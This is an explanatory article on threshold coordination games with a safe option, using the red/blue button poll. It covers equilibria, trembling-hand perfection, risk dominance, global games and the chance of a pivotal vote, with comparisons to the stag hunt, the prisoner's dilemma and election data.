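# Threshold coordination games with a safe option: cooperation, pivotal votes and risk

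## What is the game, and how does it differ from the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt?

A threshold coordination game with a safe option is a group decision in which each person picks one of two actions without knowing what the others will do. The safe action gives her the same result whatever the others choose. The joint action protects everyone if enough people take it, but harms those who took it if too few do. The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, two standard games about cooperation, but differs from both. Most people who know the game know it as the red and blue button poll.

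Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, posted the best-known version on X on 24 April 2026. Everyone in the world privately votes by pressing a red or blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. If fewer than half do, only those who pressed red live. Blue is the joint action, and red is the safe action because anyone who presses it lives in either case.

The question predates Urban's poll. Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* traces it to a Reddit poll of 20 April 2023, which had the same two buttons. On 13 August 2023 the X user lisatomic5 posted a version with pills instead of buttons, credited to a twelve-year-old, which drew 68,774 votes. Blue won all three polls. The wordings differ in ways that matter a little. The pill poll concerned only the people who answered it, while Urban's covers everyone in the world, which read literally includes infants.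 Under the pill wording, blue fails if exactly half choose it, whereas Urban's rules don't cover a tie.

### The rules in general form

Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025), in *Unrewarded Cooperation*, turned the poll into a game that people can play for money. It has an odd number of players, N, so ties cannot happen. A player who takes the safe action receives a reward, R. A player who takes the joint action also receives R if more than half the group takes it, and a smaller amount, C, otherwise. R was £1 and C was nothing in the basic version of their experiment, while in the poll R is living and C is dying.

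The threshold is the number or share of people who must take the joint action for it to succeed. Under majority rule that means three people out of five, or four out of seven, but the same game works with a threshold of 10% or 80%. For any one player the payoffs look like this:

| | Threshold reached | Threshold missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint action (blue)** | R (she lives) | C (she dies) |
| **Safe action (red)** | R (she lives) | R (she lives) |

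Three of the four cells hold the same payoff. The top right, where she presses blue and the group misses the threshold, is worse. She therefore does equally well with either button if the group reaches the threshold, and better with red if it doesn't. One action weakly dominates another when it is never worse for the chooser and sometimes better, so red weakly dominates blue for anyone who cares only about her own survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines an action as strictly dominant when it does better whatever the other player does. Red doesn't meet that definition, because blue pressers also live when blue wins a majority.

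In the table, the other players' choices determine whether the group reaches the threshold. That is usually the case, but a player can also be pivotal, meaning that her choice alone decides the outcome. Suppose five people play and three must press blue. A player is pivotal when exactly two of the other four press blue. Pressing blue then puts the whole group in the left column, and pressing red puts it in the right. She lives either way, but the two who pressed blue live only if she also presses blue. A purely selfish player therefore has nothing at stake when she is pivotal, because her choice affects only whether other people live.

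In *Pressing the Button*, the philosopher Nicholas Kreuder (2026) draws a similar grid for the poll, with no column for the pivotal case. He considers a deciding vote close to a statistical impossibility when more than eight billion people press. But he grants that, with so many people, that one vote could decide whether billions live.

### Five people, counted out

The five-person version is small enough to list in full.

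| Blue presses | Red presses | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All five players survive if nobody presses blue or if at least three do. If only one or two press blue, those players die. Two blue presses is therefore the worst result. All five would have lived if one more player had pressed blue, and four would have lived if one of the two had pressed red instead. Both one and two blue presses count as coordination failures, outcomes worse for the group than another it could have reached by choosing differently together.

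The same pattern holds in larger groups. With an odd number N of people under majority rule, if blue falls one press short, (N − 1)/2 people die, just under half the group. In a world of eight billion, a 5% blue share means 400 million deaths and a 49% share means about 3.9 billion. A higher threshold makes a near miss worse. If a hundred people need eighty blue presses and get seventy-nine, only twenty-one survive.

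With money at stake, the group's total earnings still follow a sawtooth, and only its depth changes. In the seven-player game of Konovalov and colleagues, the safe option pays £1 (R) and a failed joint action pays nothing (C). The group earns £7 in total if nobody takes the joint action, £6, £5 and £4 if one, two and three people take it, and £7 again if four do. Each person in a failed attempt reduces the total by R − C, so when the experimenters raised C to 50p, the loss from being one person short dropped from £3 to £1.50.

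A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. All five players pressing red is one, because anyone who switched to blue alone would die. All five pressing blue is another, but a weaker one, because a player who switched to red would neither gain nor lose. Everyone survives in both, so the number of survivors gives the group no reason to prefer either. The players have no way to see which equilibrium the others are heading for.

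A player in the poll knows the rules exactly and is uncertain only about what the other players will do. Economists call this strategic uncertainty, and they distinguish it from uncertainty about nature, such as the roll of a die.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels the four payoffs T (temptation), for a player who defects while the other cooperates; R (reward), for each player when both cooperate; P (punishment), for each player when both defect; and S (sucker's payoff), for a player who cooperates while the other defects. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S. Each player therefore gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less when both defect (P) than when both cooperate (R).

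Two of those gaps make the prisoner's dilemma a dilemma. T exceeds R, so a defector gains at a cooperator's expense, and R exceeds P, so two defectors do worse than two cooperators. The button poll has neither gap. With two players, a majority means both of them, and the payoffs are T = R = P > S. A red presser survives whatever the other person presses but gains nothing more, and two red pressers do exactly as well as two blue ones. The encyclopedia also describes a "weak" prisoner's dilemma that allows some ties, but R must still be strictly greater than P, so the poll does not qualify.

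The game also doesn't meet the textbook definition of a prisoners' dilemma. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* calls a game a prisoners' dilemma when its dominant strategies lead to one outcome and some other outcome would pay every player more. No outcome pays every player more than universal red, which already gives everyone the best available payoff. Konovalov and colleagues borrow the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" from the prisoners' dilemma, which is convenient but suggests cheating that the payoffs don't support.

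### The stag hunt

The stag hunt resembles this game more closely. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, each hunter gets 2 if both hunt the stag, a hare is worth 1, and someone who hunts the stag alone gets 0. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's version, in *The Stag Hunt*, hunting hare is exactly the safe action, because its payoff does not depend on what others do.

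The stag hunt becomes the two-player button poll if the stag is worth 1 to each hunter instead of 2. Konovalov and colleagues similarly describe their game as a stag hunt for many players in which the stag is worth no more than the hare. Skyrms sees a tension in the stag hunt between risk and mutual benefit. The poll keeps the risk but removes the benefit, because two players who succeed together do no better than two who both stay safe.

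The safe payoff, k, connects the button poll to the participation games in Kim, Min and Wooders (2024). *Viable Nash Equilibria* defines these games by k, the number of players n and a success threshold t. A participant gets 1 if more than t people participate and 0 otherwise. A non-participant gets k, which is between 0 and 1. In the paper's laboratory sessions, k was the chance of winning €8 in a lottery, either one half or three quarters. When k = 0.5, a self-interested player does better by participating if she thinks success is more likely than not. As k rises, she needs more confidence. At k = 1, just outside the range the paper allows, the game becomes the button poll, and she gains nothing by participating even if she is certain that enough others will.

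### The threshold public good

Suppose villagers want a bridge that will be built only if a minimum number of them pay. Anyone can then cross it, including those who paid nothing. Economists call this a threshold public good. Kim and colleagues note that every player benefits when a public good reaches its threshold, whereas only the participants benefit in their own participation games.

Each villager has one coin to keep or pay in, and the bridge is worth two coins to each of them. A villager who pays ends up with 2 if the bridge goes up and 0 if it doesn't. One who keeps her coin ends up with 3 if it goes up and 1 if it doesn't. Here are those payoffs beside simple ones for the other games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the two-person stag hunt, "enough others" means the other player.

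| | Joint action, enough others join | Joint action, too few join | Safe action, enough others join | Safe action, too few join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button poll | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Threshold public good | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

"Safe" fits the last two rows only loosely, because there the payoff for holding back depends on what the others do. These two rows look identical, but the games differ when a villager is pivotal. If the bridge needs exactly one more coin, paying raises her payoff from 1 to 2, so it is in her self-interest, whereas cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma always lowers the cooperator's own payoff. A stag hunter whose partner is already hunting stag also goes from 1 to 2 by joining. The pivotal button presser gets 1 whichever button she presses. The poll is the only one of the four games in which a self-interested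 player gains neither by exploiting the others nor by joining them.

### Real situations with a similar shape

Exact real-world examples of this game are hard to find. A financial one would be a fund that returns every deposit without interest if enough people pay in and otherwise keeps all the money, but there is no obvious reason for anyone to set up such a fund.

Konovalov and colleagues give the example of an uprising against a totalitarian government, which can succeed only if enough people take part. Staying at home corresponds to red, and if too few people revolt, the regime punishes those who did. But a successful revolt leaves people better off than if everyone had stayed at home, which makes the uprising more like a stag hunt. Those who stayed at home usually share in the new freedom, as the villagers share the bridge.

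Bank runs are closer to the poll in one respect, since depositors who leave their money in the bank lose it if too many others withdraw, but if most leave it in, the bank stays open and pays everyone. Konovalov and colleagues name a 2013 bank-run experiment by Shurchkov as the closest work to their own, and point out that in that experiment, successfully resisting the run pays more than it costs to take part. A real run also differs from the poll because a bank can run out of cash while people are still queuing. Withdrawing is therefore safe only for those who get there early, whereas the red button protects everyone who presses it, however many do.

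## What does self-interest alone recommend?

Someone who cares only about her own survival has no positive reason to press blue, because red weakly dominates it. But a blue majority can still be a Nash equilibrium, because when blue wins, red does no better than blue and nobody gains by switching. If red did strictly better whatever the others chose, anyone who pressed blue would gain by switching, so no equilibrium could include a blue press.

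### Which outcomes are equilibria

Five people with two buttons can vote in 32 ways. If blue needs three presses, 17 of the 32 are Nash equilibria. In one of them everybody presses red, and in the other sixteen three or more people press blue. Everyone survives in all 17, so nobody can do better by switching. This holds even when exactly three people press blue, since a pivotal player who switches to red also lives. The remaining fifteen combinations have one or two blue presses, and anyone who pressed blue would have lived by pressing red.

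The same pattern holds in larger groups. Konovalov and colleagues point out that an equilibrium can include some chance of joint action only if that action is certain to succeed. One player can even decide by coin toss, as long as enough others are sure to press blue to reach the threshold without her. Konovalov and colleagues also note that the blue majority in the 2023 pill poll was itself an equilibrium.

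These equilibria are not equally robust. In the survey *Strategic equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) calls an equilibrium strict when each player's action is her only best reply to the others' actions. Everyone pressing red is a strict equilibrium, but a blue majority is not. If all five players press blue, two can switch to red without making anyone worse off, but if a third switches, the two still pressing blue die. Selfish players have no incentive to switch back before that happens.

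Under a weaker standard than equilibrium, a player's action need only be a best reply to some belief she could reasonably hold. Blue meets this standard because it ties for best if she is certain of a blue majority. Van Damme cautions that a rational player might be unwilling to play a best reply that is dominated. Ruling blue out for selfish players requires a reason to break ties against it.

### Selten's trembling-hand test

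Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, supplied such a reason by treating perfect rationality as the limit of slightly imperfect rationality. He was mainly concerned with games played in several stages, where an equilibrium can prescribe foolish behaviour at points the players never expect to reach. For a game with one simultaneous choice, van Damme gives a version of the test that comes down to four steps:

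1. Take an equilibrium, such as all five people pressing blue.
2. Give each player a small, independent chance of pressing a button she didn't intend to press, so that every combination of votes becomes possible.
3. Check whether each player's intended action is still a best reply, now that the others may slip.
4. Let the chance of a slip shrink towards zero. The equilibrium passes if the intended actions remain best replies all the way down, for at least one pattern of slips.

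Economists call an equilibrium that passes trembling-hand perfect.

Suppose each of the five intends to press blue but has a 1% chance of pressing red by mistake. A blue presser dies if at least three of the other four slip, which happens about four times in a million. Pressing red carries no risk, so it is better for her. Cutting the chance of a slip to 0.1% lowers the risk of pressing blue to about four in a billion, but red is still better, so universal blue fails the test. A bare majority of three fails by much more, because each blue presser then depends on both of the other blue pressers. With a 1% chance of a slip, she dies about 2% of the time.

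Now suppose everyone intends to press red. Someone who deliberately pressed blue would survive only if at least two of the other four pressed it by mistake, a chance of about 0.06%. Red remains the best reply for every pattern of slips, although one pattern would have been enough.

The result doesn't depend on there being five players. Van Damme states that no equilibrium of a simultaneous game passes if it includes a weakly dominated action, and that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that passes. The first fact holds because slips make every combination of votes possible, including those in which the dominated action does worse, which breaks the tie. In the button poll, the only equilibrium that passes is the one in which everyone chooses the safe option.

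Self-interest favors the safe option whether the risk of cooperating is four in a million or one in three, because a selfish player gains no more from joint success than from safety. If she gained even slightly more, cooperating could be the better choice.

### Adding a bonus for joint success

Let the safe action pay 1, a failed joint action pay 0, and a successful one pay 1 + g, where g is a bonus. Write q for the chance that the group reaches the threshold if she joins. In the five-person game, q is the chance that at least two of the other four join. Joining is then worth q(1 + g) on average, and staying safe is worth 1. She should join if

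q > 1/(1 + g).

| Bonus g | Joint success pays | Chance of success must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 91% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% |

The top row is the button poll. Joining would be better than staying safe only if the chance of success were above 100%, which is impossible, and the two are equally good only when success is certain. Over-optimism therefore can't explain why a selfish player would press blue. Konovalov and colleagues make the same point about their own game.

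Only those who join receive the bonus. A selfish person might well prefer a world that hasn't just lost half its population, but she would also enjoy that world after pressing red, as long as blue won without her. A benefit that everyone shares gives her a reason to join only if her vote might be pivotal.

With any positive g the game becomes a stag hunt, and only two of the 17 equilibria survive, one with everybody safe and one with everybody joining. The others disappear because, when three or four of the five are joining, those who stayed safe miss out on the bonus and would rather switch. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, prove the same for a broad class of games in which the risky action pays more as more people take it. These games have exactly two equilibria in which no player randomises, and both are strict.

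Strict equilibria pass Selten's test, so the test no longer separates the two equilibria. In the five-person game with a 1% chance of a slip, a bonus of about four millionths of the safe payoff is enough to make joining a best reply when the others intend to join. The required bonus shrinks as slips become rarer. The trembling-hand case for universal safety therefore holds only when g is exactly zero.

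### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory of how to choose between equilibria. Two of its criteria help determine which of the two equilibria selfish players should expect when there is a bonus. One is payoff dominance, which holds when every player earns more in one equilibrium than in the other. Universal joining payoff-dominates universal safety whenever g is positive.

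Risk dominance compares how much players lose by being wrong about each other. With two players who must both join, a player who abandons the joint equilibrium loses g, and one who abandons the safe equilibrium loses 1. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses risk-dominates. That product is g² for joining and 1 for safety, so joining risk-dominates only if g is above 1, which means the payoff from success must be more than twice the safe payoff. The result is the same if each player thinks the other is equally likely to join or stay safe, because joining then has an average payoff of (1 + g)/2, which exceeds the safe payoff of 1 only if g is above 1. In the button poll, neither equilibrium payoff-dominates, and safety risk-dominates.

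For g between 0 and 1, the criteria select different equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance because they thought rational players can rely on one another's collective rationality. Van Damme doesn't find their arguments compelling, and reports that they admitted the weakness in their book's postscript.

An older argument for the better-paying equilibrium comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. If the players could talk, they would persuade each other to choose it, and since they all know this, they don't need to talk. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this nearly assumes collective rationality instead of deriving it from what individuals have reason to do. In their example, accepting a bet wins you $10,000 if another person, whom you can't contact, accepts a similar bet, and loses you $90,000 if she declines. You both do better if you both accept, but they think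 many people would hesitate, even after a conversation. In the notation above, this is a stag hunt with g equal to one ninth, so accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure that she will accept too.

Van Damme also reports an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that talking wouldn't help in a stag hunt where a hare hunter does better if the other player goes after the stag. Each player will then urge the other to hunt stag whatever she plans to do herself, so the other learns nothing from hearing it. In the game considered here, the safe action yields 1 regardless of what others do, so a player who intends to take it gains nothing by misleading anyone.

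### Small doubts about the payoffs

Global games offer another way to choose between the equilibria, based on the players' information. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs and each player sees them with a small private error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that with two players and two actions, everyone must play the risk-dominant equilibrium when the errors are vanishingly small. Their stag hunt paper extends the method to larger groups, and an example with five people and some money can illustrate the reasoning.

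Suppose joint success pays £100 each, failure pays nothing, and three people must join. The safe payoff is equally likely to be any value from slightly below zero to slightly above £100. Each player privately receives an estimate of the safe payoff that may be a few pence out.

A player whose estimate is above £100 stays safe, because even success would pay less. A player whose estimate is exactly £100 knows that anyone with a higher estimate will stay safe, so at best only the players with lower estimates join. She can't tell from her own estimate whether her error was high or low compared with the others', so the number of players below her is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. She needs at least two of them to join, so the chance of success is at most 3 in 5. Joining is therefore worth no more than £60, and she stays safe.

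Everyone can work this out, so everyone knows that a player with an estimate of £100 will stay safe. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower estimates, and so on down to £60. A similar argument works upwards from zero. A player with a negative estimate joins because even failure would pay more than safety. A player with an estimate just above zero can count on everyone with a lower estimate joining, so her chance of success is at least 3 in 5 and joining is worth at least £60. The two arguments meet at £60, so players join if their estimate is below £60 and stay safe if it is above, however small the errors in their estimates are.

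For a very large group, Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, reduce this to a procedure that requires no reasoning about other players' reasoning. The player estimates the payoffs, assumes that every share of joiners from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and chooses the best action on that assumption. They call this belief Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally probable. The belief need not be accurate, since a player whose estimate is far from the switching point can often predict the others quite well. The procedure still leads her to the same action as the full argument.

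If the threshold is a share t of the group, and every share of joiners is equally likely, the chance of reaching it is 1 − t. Putting that in place of q in the earlier rule gives the condition for joining:

(1 + g)(1 − t) > 1.

The payoff from success must be more than 1.11 times the safe payoff if the threshold is 10%, twice at 50%, five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. In small groups a player's own vote helps a little, so the figure is only 1.67 times for a majority of five.

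Morris and Shin's model of a loan has the same structure. Investors who renew a loan get 1 if the project behind it survives and 0 if it collapses, while those who pull out keep collateral worth less than 1. The project survives if enough of them renew. Better collateral protects anyone who pulls out, but it also makes pulling out more attractive, which can cause a project to collapse when it would otherwise have survived. When collateral is low, the second effect is larger, so raising it makes the loan worth less. Improving the safe option causes a similar coordination failure among the five players above. With a safe payoff of £59 they all join and earn £100 each, but at £61 they all stay safe and each earn £39 less.

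### How much weight the rule can bear

Theories that agree about two players can disagree about five. van Damme and Carlsson compare their result with risk dominance and two relatives of it. Harsanyi and Selten suppose that each player expects the others either all to join or all to stay safe, with odds nobody else can see. Treating all such odds as equally likely, an observer would predict that each player joins with probability g/(1 + g), independently of the rest, and joining risk-dominates if it pays against that prediction. The economist Werner Güth proposed using the two-player rule for groups of any size. With Brigitte Kalkofen he also proposed checking whether joining pays when each of the others in effect tosses a fair coin. These are their requirements for five players who need three to join:

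| Method | Success must pay more than this multiple of the safe payoff |
|---|---|
| Two-player rule (Güth) | 2.00 |
| Risk dominance (Harsanyi and Selten) | 1.75 |
| Small payoff doubts (van Damme and Carlsson) | 1.67 |
| Fair coins (Güth and Kalkofen) | 1.45 |

The payoff-doubt method has the best foundation of the four, since it derives the players' beliefs from their information instead of stipulating them. But the unravelling happens only when the players' estimates concern a common payoff, so that a high estimate makes a player suspect that others have high ones too. Independent doubts don't single out either equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson show this with hunters who each have a small, independent chance of coming across a tempting hare. If all five must cooperate and each has a 1% chance of being tempted away, a hunter can still be 96% confident that the other four will stay. Hunting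 the stag then remains an equilibrium as long as the burden of the effort is at most 96% of the value of her share.

Morris and Shin find that a precise public announcement also brings back multiple equilibria, unless the private estimates are precise enough by comparison. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, shows that with more than two actions, tiny errors still leave a single outcome, but which one can depend on the fine details of the errors.

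The button poll fits the assumptions badly. Everyone reads the same rules, so nobody has private information about what the buttons do. The upward half of the argument also needs some possibility that the safe action is worse than a failed joint action, which here would mean that pressing red is worse than dying. Without that possibility, only the downward half works. It can still show that selfish players will stay safe when (1 + g)(1 − t) is below 1, but when the expression is above 1, both equilibria remain and the argument doesn't show that players will join. The poll has no bonus, so the expression is 1 − t. That is below 1 at any threshold, and no private doubts about the payoffs would give a selfish player a reason to press blue.

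The trembling-hand result shows that red is the correct choice for selfish players who think that others might slip. People who argue for red sometimes cite it as proof that red is correct in general, but every step from weak dominance onwards uses payoffs that count only what happens to the chooser. If she also cares whether other people live, blue is better for her when she is pivotal, so red no longer weakly dominates and the theorem no longer excludes blue. She would also care about the slips, because if eight billion people all meant to press red and 1% pressed blue by mistake, 80 million would die. Selten's test includes those mistakes, but a selfish player's payoffs don't include other people's deaths.

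## When is one vote worth the risk?

Pressing blue is risky, but it has a possible benefit for a player who cares about other people. How much that benefit counts depends on her concern weight, v, the value she places on a stranger's life relative to her own. At v = 1 she values the two equally. At v = 0.1 she would give her life to save more than ten strangers, but not fewer.

### What her vote can change

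Let N now be the number of other players, and assume N is even so that the whole group can't tie. She doesn't know how the others will vote, but there are only three cases.

| Others who press blue | If she presses red | If she presses blue | What blue changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than N/2 | Everyone lives | Everyone lives | Nothing |
| Exactly N/2 | Those N/2 people die | Everyone lives | Saves N/2 people |
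| Fewer than N/2 | They die | They die, and so does she | Costs her life |

She should therefore press blue if

v × N/2 × P(exactly N/2 others press blue) > P(fewer than N/2 do).

The left side is the average number of strangers her vote saves, multiplied by how much she cares about each one. The right side is her chance of dying. The rule assumes that her choice is no evidence of what anyone else will choose.

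In the five-person game, N is 4. If she thinks each of the other four will in effect toss a coin, the chance that exactly two press blue is 6 in 16, and the chance that fewer do is 5 in 16. Pressing blue then saves 0.75 strangers on average at a 31% risk of death, so it is worthwhile if v is above 0.42. If she thinks the number of others who press blue is equally likely to be anything from zero to four, pressing blue saves 0.4 strangers on average at a 40% risk, so v must be above 1.

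That second belief leads to the same result in a group of any size. With a hundred other players, there are 101 equally likely totals. If she pressed blue, she would die under fifty of them and save fifty people under one. This is Morris and Shin's Laplacian belief again, and under it a player who values strangers' lives exactly as much as her own has no reason to prefer either button.

### Why the size of the group cancels

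Kreuder is right that a deciding vote is extremely unlikely when eight billion people press. But the number of people a deciding vote would save grows in proportion to the size of the group, and under a reasonable kind of uncertainty the chance of casting one shrinks in inverse proportion, so the expected number saved stays about the same.

Let F(1/2) be the probability, in her view, that less than half of the others press blue. Let f be the density of her belief, which measures how much probability she puts near each possible share. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that the blue share will land between 49.5% and 50.5%, for example, her density at one half is about 2. The possible shares are 1/N apart, so the chance of landing on exactly one half is about f(1/2)/N. Putting that into the rule gives

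v × N/2 × f(1/2)/N > F(1/2).

N cancels, which leaves

v > 2F(1/2)/f(1/2).

Suppose she expects 60% of people to press blue, and her uncertainty follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so she is about two-thirds sure the share will be between 50% and 70%. Her density at one half is then 2.42. Among eight billion people, the chance of a tie is about one in 3.3 billion and breaking it would save four billion, so her vote saves 1.2 people on average. The average would be the same in a country of ten million, where a tie is 800 times as likely but breaking it saves 1/800 as many people.

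The table keeps the same standard deviation and changes the expected share. The last row is for a player who thinks every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

| Expected blue share | Her chance of dying if she presses blue | Strangers saved on average | v must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 1.21 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.99 | 0.25 |
| 45% | 69% | 1.76 | 0.39 |
| 40% | 84% | 1.21 | 0.70 |
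| 35% | 93% | 0.65 | 1.44 |
| No idea (uniform) | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A player who expects 45% to press blue will probably die if she presses it. Blue is still the better choice if she would give her life for two strangers. If she expects 35%, blue is better only if she values a stranger's life well above her own. For someone who values both lives equally, blue becomes the better choice when the expected share rises above about 37%.

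The same reasoning works for thresholds other than one half. If success requires a share t of players to press blue, a pivotal vote saves tN people, and the condition becomes v > F(t)/(t × f(t)). A player who expects 60% to press blue needs v above 0.13 under majority rule, but above 2.26 if the threshold is 80%. With a uniform belief, the cutoff is 1 at every threshold.

### Two models of a close vote

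The cancellation depends on what kind of uncertainty she has. Suppose she knows the probability p that any given person will press blue, and people choose independently. The number of blue presses then has the same distribution as the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Economists and political scientists have often used this model to calculate the chance of a decisive vote, and it gives very different results.

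Owen and Grofman (1984), in *To vote or not to vote*, derived a convenient approximation for it. In the notation used here, the chance of an exact tie is about

√(2/(πN)) × e^(−2N(p − 1/2)²).

When p is exactly one half, the second factor is 1 and the chance of a decisive vote falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of N. The website Understanding Uncertainty applied this formula to a motion on which 1,362 voters split evenly and got a chance of about 1 in 46. For a hundred million voters, Owen and Grofman put the chance at about 8 in 100,000. When p is not one half, the second factor makes the chance fall much faster as N grows. With a thousand voters and p = 0.6, Owen and Grofman found a chance on the order of one in a hundred billion.

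With eight billion button pressers, the model gives strangely different advice for values of p only two percentage points apart. At p = 0.5, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 112,000, so pressing blue saves about 36,000 people on average and carries a 50% risk of death. Even someone who would give her life only to save at least 72,000 strangers should press blue. At p = 0.49, the chance of a tie is about one in 10^695,000 and anyone who presses blue is practically certain to die, so nobody should press it. At p = 0.51, a tie is again almost impossible, but death is so unlikely that pressing blue is worthwhile for any v above about six billionths.

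The philosopher Jason Brennan used the same model to argue that voting to change an election's result is pointless. In his example, described by Barnett (2020) in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, a candidate's victory is worth $33 billion to the public, and about 122 million people vote, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting her. One more vote for her is then worth $4.77 × 10^−2650. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) compares this with a 1965 result by John Banzhaf, who used the same model with each voter's chance set at exactly 50%. Banzhaf found that the chance of one vote deciding the election was roughly one in the square root of the number of voters. The two answers differ by thousands of orders of magnitude because the model puts nearly all the probability in a narrow range of vote shares, which is centered exactly on 50% in Banzhaf's case and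 slightly to one side in Brennan's.

Both ways of treating p go back at least to the 1970s. Owen and Grofman cite I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer's 1975 paper in connection with the square-root result. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (2001), Mulligan and Hunter list the same paper, along with Chamberlain and Rothschild's *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (1981), among those that discuss whether voters know p. A voter who doesn't know p must average the chance of a tie over every value p might have. Values away from one half contribute almost nothing to that average, which Mulligan and Hunter show is about f(1/2)/(N + 1). For a large group this is the density formula from the button poll. Both models treat votes as tosses of a biased coin, and they differ only in whether the player knows the bias.

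### Which belief is defensible

Election results fit the model in which p is uncertain far better than the known-probability model. Mulligan and Hunter examined 16,577 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1898 and 1992. The average race had around 100,000 votes, and the winner received about 61% of them. With those averages, the known-probability model puts the chance of a tie or a one-vote margin at about 1 in 10^1108. The frequency they observed was about 1 in 20,000.

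They also studied 40,036 state legislative elections between 1968 and 1989, of which two were tied and seven were decided by a single vote. They grouped races by size, counted those decided by up to 100 votes, and estimated that the chance of a tie or one-vote margin is roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes cast, as the density formula predicts. At 20,000 votes, the estimated chance was about 1 in 6,000, which corresponds to an f(1/2) of about 2.

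Mulligan and Hunter looked up newspaper reports on the ten federal and state races recorded as tied or decided by one vote, and found that only five had kept such a margin in the latest count. In the one federal case, from New York in 1910, the winner later said that officials had found five more of his votes. Replacing the official counts with the later ones for those ten races halves the estimated frequency of such elections. That is a serious correction to the density model, but the halved frequency is still far higher than a prediction of one in 10^1108.

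Ord gives an example from Victoria, Australia. In 1985, control of the state's upper house came down to a single vote in one district, in an election with almost 2.5 million voters. Brennan's version of the model implies that nothing like this should happen in the lifetime of the universe.

The economist Dan Usher (2014), in *An alternative explanation of the chance of casting a pivotal vote*, explains the failure by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. One is person-by-person randomness, in which each voter has the same independent chance of voting for the left. The other is a nationwide shift that makes everyone more or less favorable to one party at once. Person-by-person randomness averages out in a large group, but a nationwide shift doesn't. The historical record broadly fits the nationwide shift.

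The known-probability model is even harder to defend for the button poll. If a player knew that each of eight billion people had an independent 49% chance of pressing blue, she would be almost certain that the final blue share lay within 0.003 percentage points of 49%. No one could predict so precisely how the world would respond to an unprecedented threat. She doesn't know how frightened people will be or how many will misunderstand the rules, and an error about either would shift her estimate for billions of people at once. Her belief should therefore be spread over a range of possible shares.

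She can't use election records to set that range, though. An f(1/2) of 2 describes contests between parties, and nobody has ever run the button poll with real deaths.

### The same argument for ordinary voting

In *Voting as a rational choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argue that voting can be rational for people who care about others. In an electorate of size N, the chance that one vote decides a close election is roughly proportional to 1/N, while the benefit to everyone affected is proportional to N. These factors cancel, so the expected benefit of a vote doesn't vanish in a large electorate. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman writes that the stakes must be high, forecasts must show a close race, and the voter must care about other people. He doesn't believe that people actually vote because of this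 calculation.

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that once the probability of a decisive vote is below one in ten thousand, it should count as zero, whatever its exact value. Gelman replies that chances of one in a million and one in a billion call for different decisions when the benefit is very large.

Barnett gives the argument in its simplest form. Let b be the average benefit to each citizen if the better candidate wins, d the chance of a decisive vote and c the cost of voting. For someone who gives everyone's interests equal weight, voting is rational if

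½ × b × N × d > c.

The factor of one half appears because a decisive vote either makes or breaks a tie, and Barnett assumes that a tie gives each candidate an even chance. If d is at least 1/N, voting is worthwhile whenever b is more than twice c. Barnett suggests that a US government that spent its revenue 5% more efficiently might be worth $500 a year to each citizen. With d at 1/N, a vote for it would be worth $250 to the public. A voter who cares about strangers only a tenth as much as herself would still value it at about $25. *Altruism and Voting*, a theoretical paper on turnout, also derives its result from concern for other voters and uncertainty about how the electorate as a whole will behave.

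The button poll also has a factor of one half, but there it arises because a pivotal blue press wins outright and saves only the half of the group that pressed blue.

A more important difference is that a voter gives up the same half hour whether her candidate wins or loses, while someone who presses blue loses nothing if blue wins and dies if it loses. Voting is more valuable in a close election and takes no more time. Pressing blue in a close poll has the best chance of saving people, but it also carries a substantial risk of death.

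Ord's essay offers a way to weigh the two without choosing a particular curve. He assumes only that a voter's belief about the result has a single peak. At least one side of the distribution then has no peak on it and rises, or at least doesn't fall, towards the centre. The total probability on that side is no smaller than the underdog's chance of winning. Spreading it evenly over the N/2 outcomes on that side makes the centre as low as it can be, so the chance of a tie is at least

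2 × (the underdog's chance)/N.

In an even contest that is 1/N, and if the underdog has a 10% chance it is 1/(5N).

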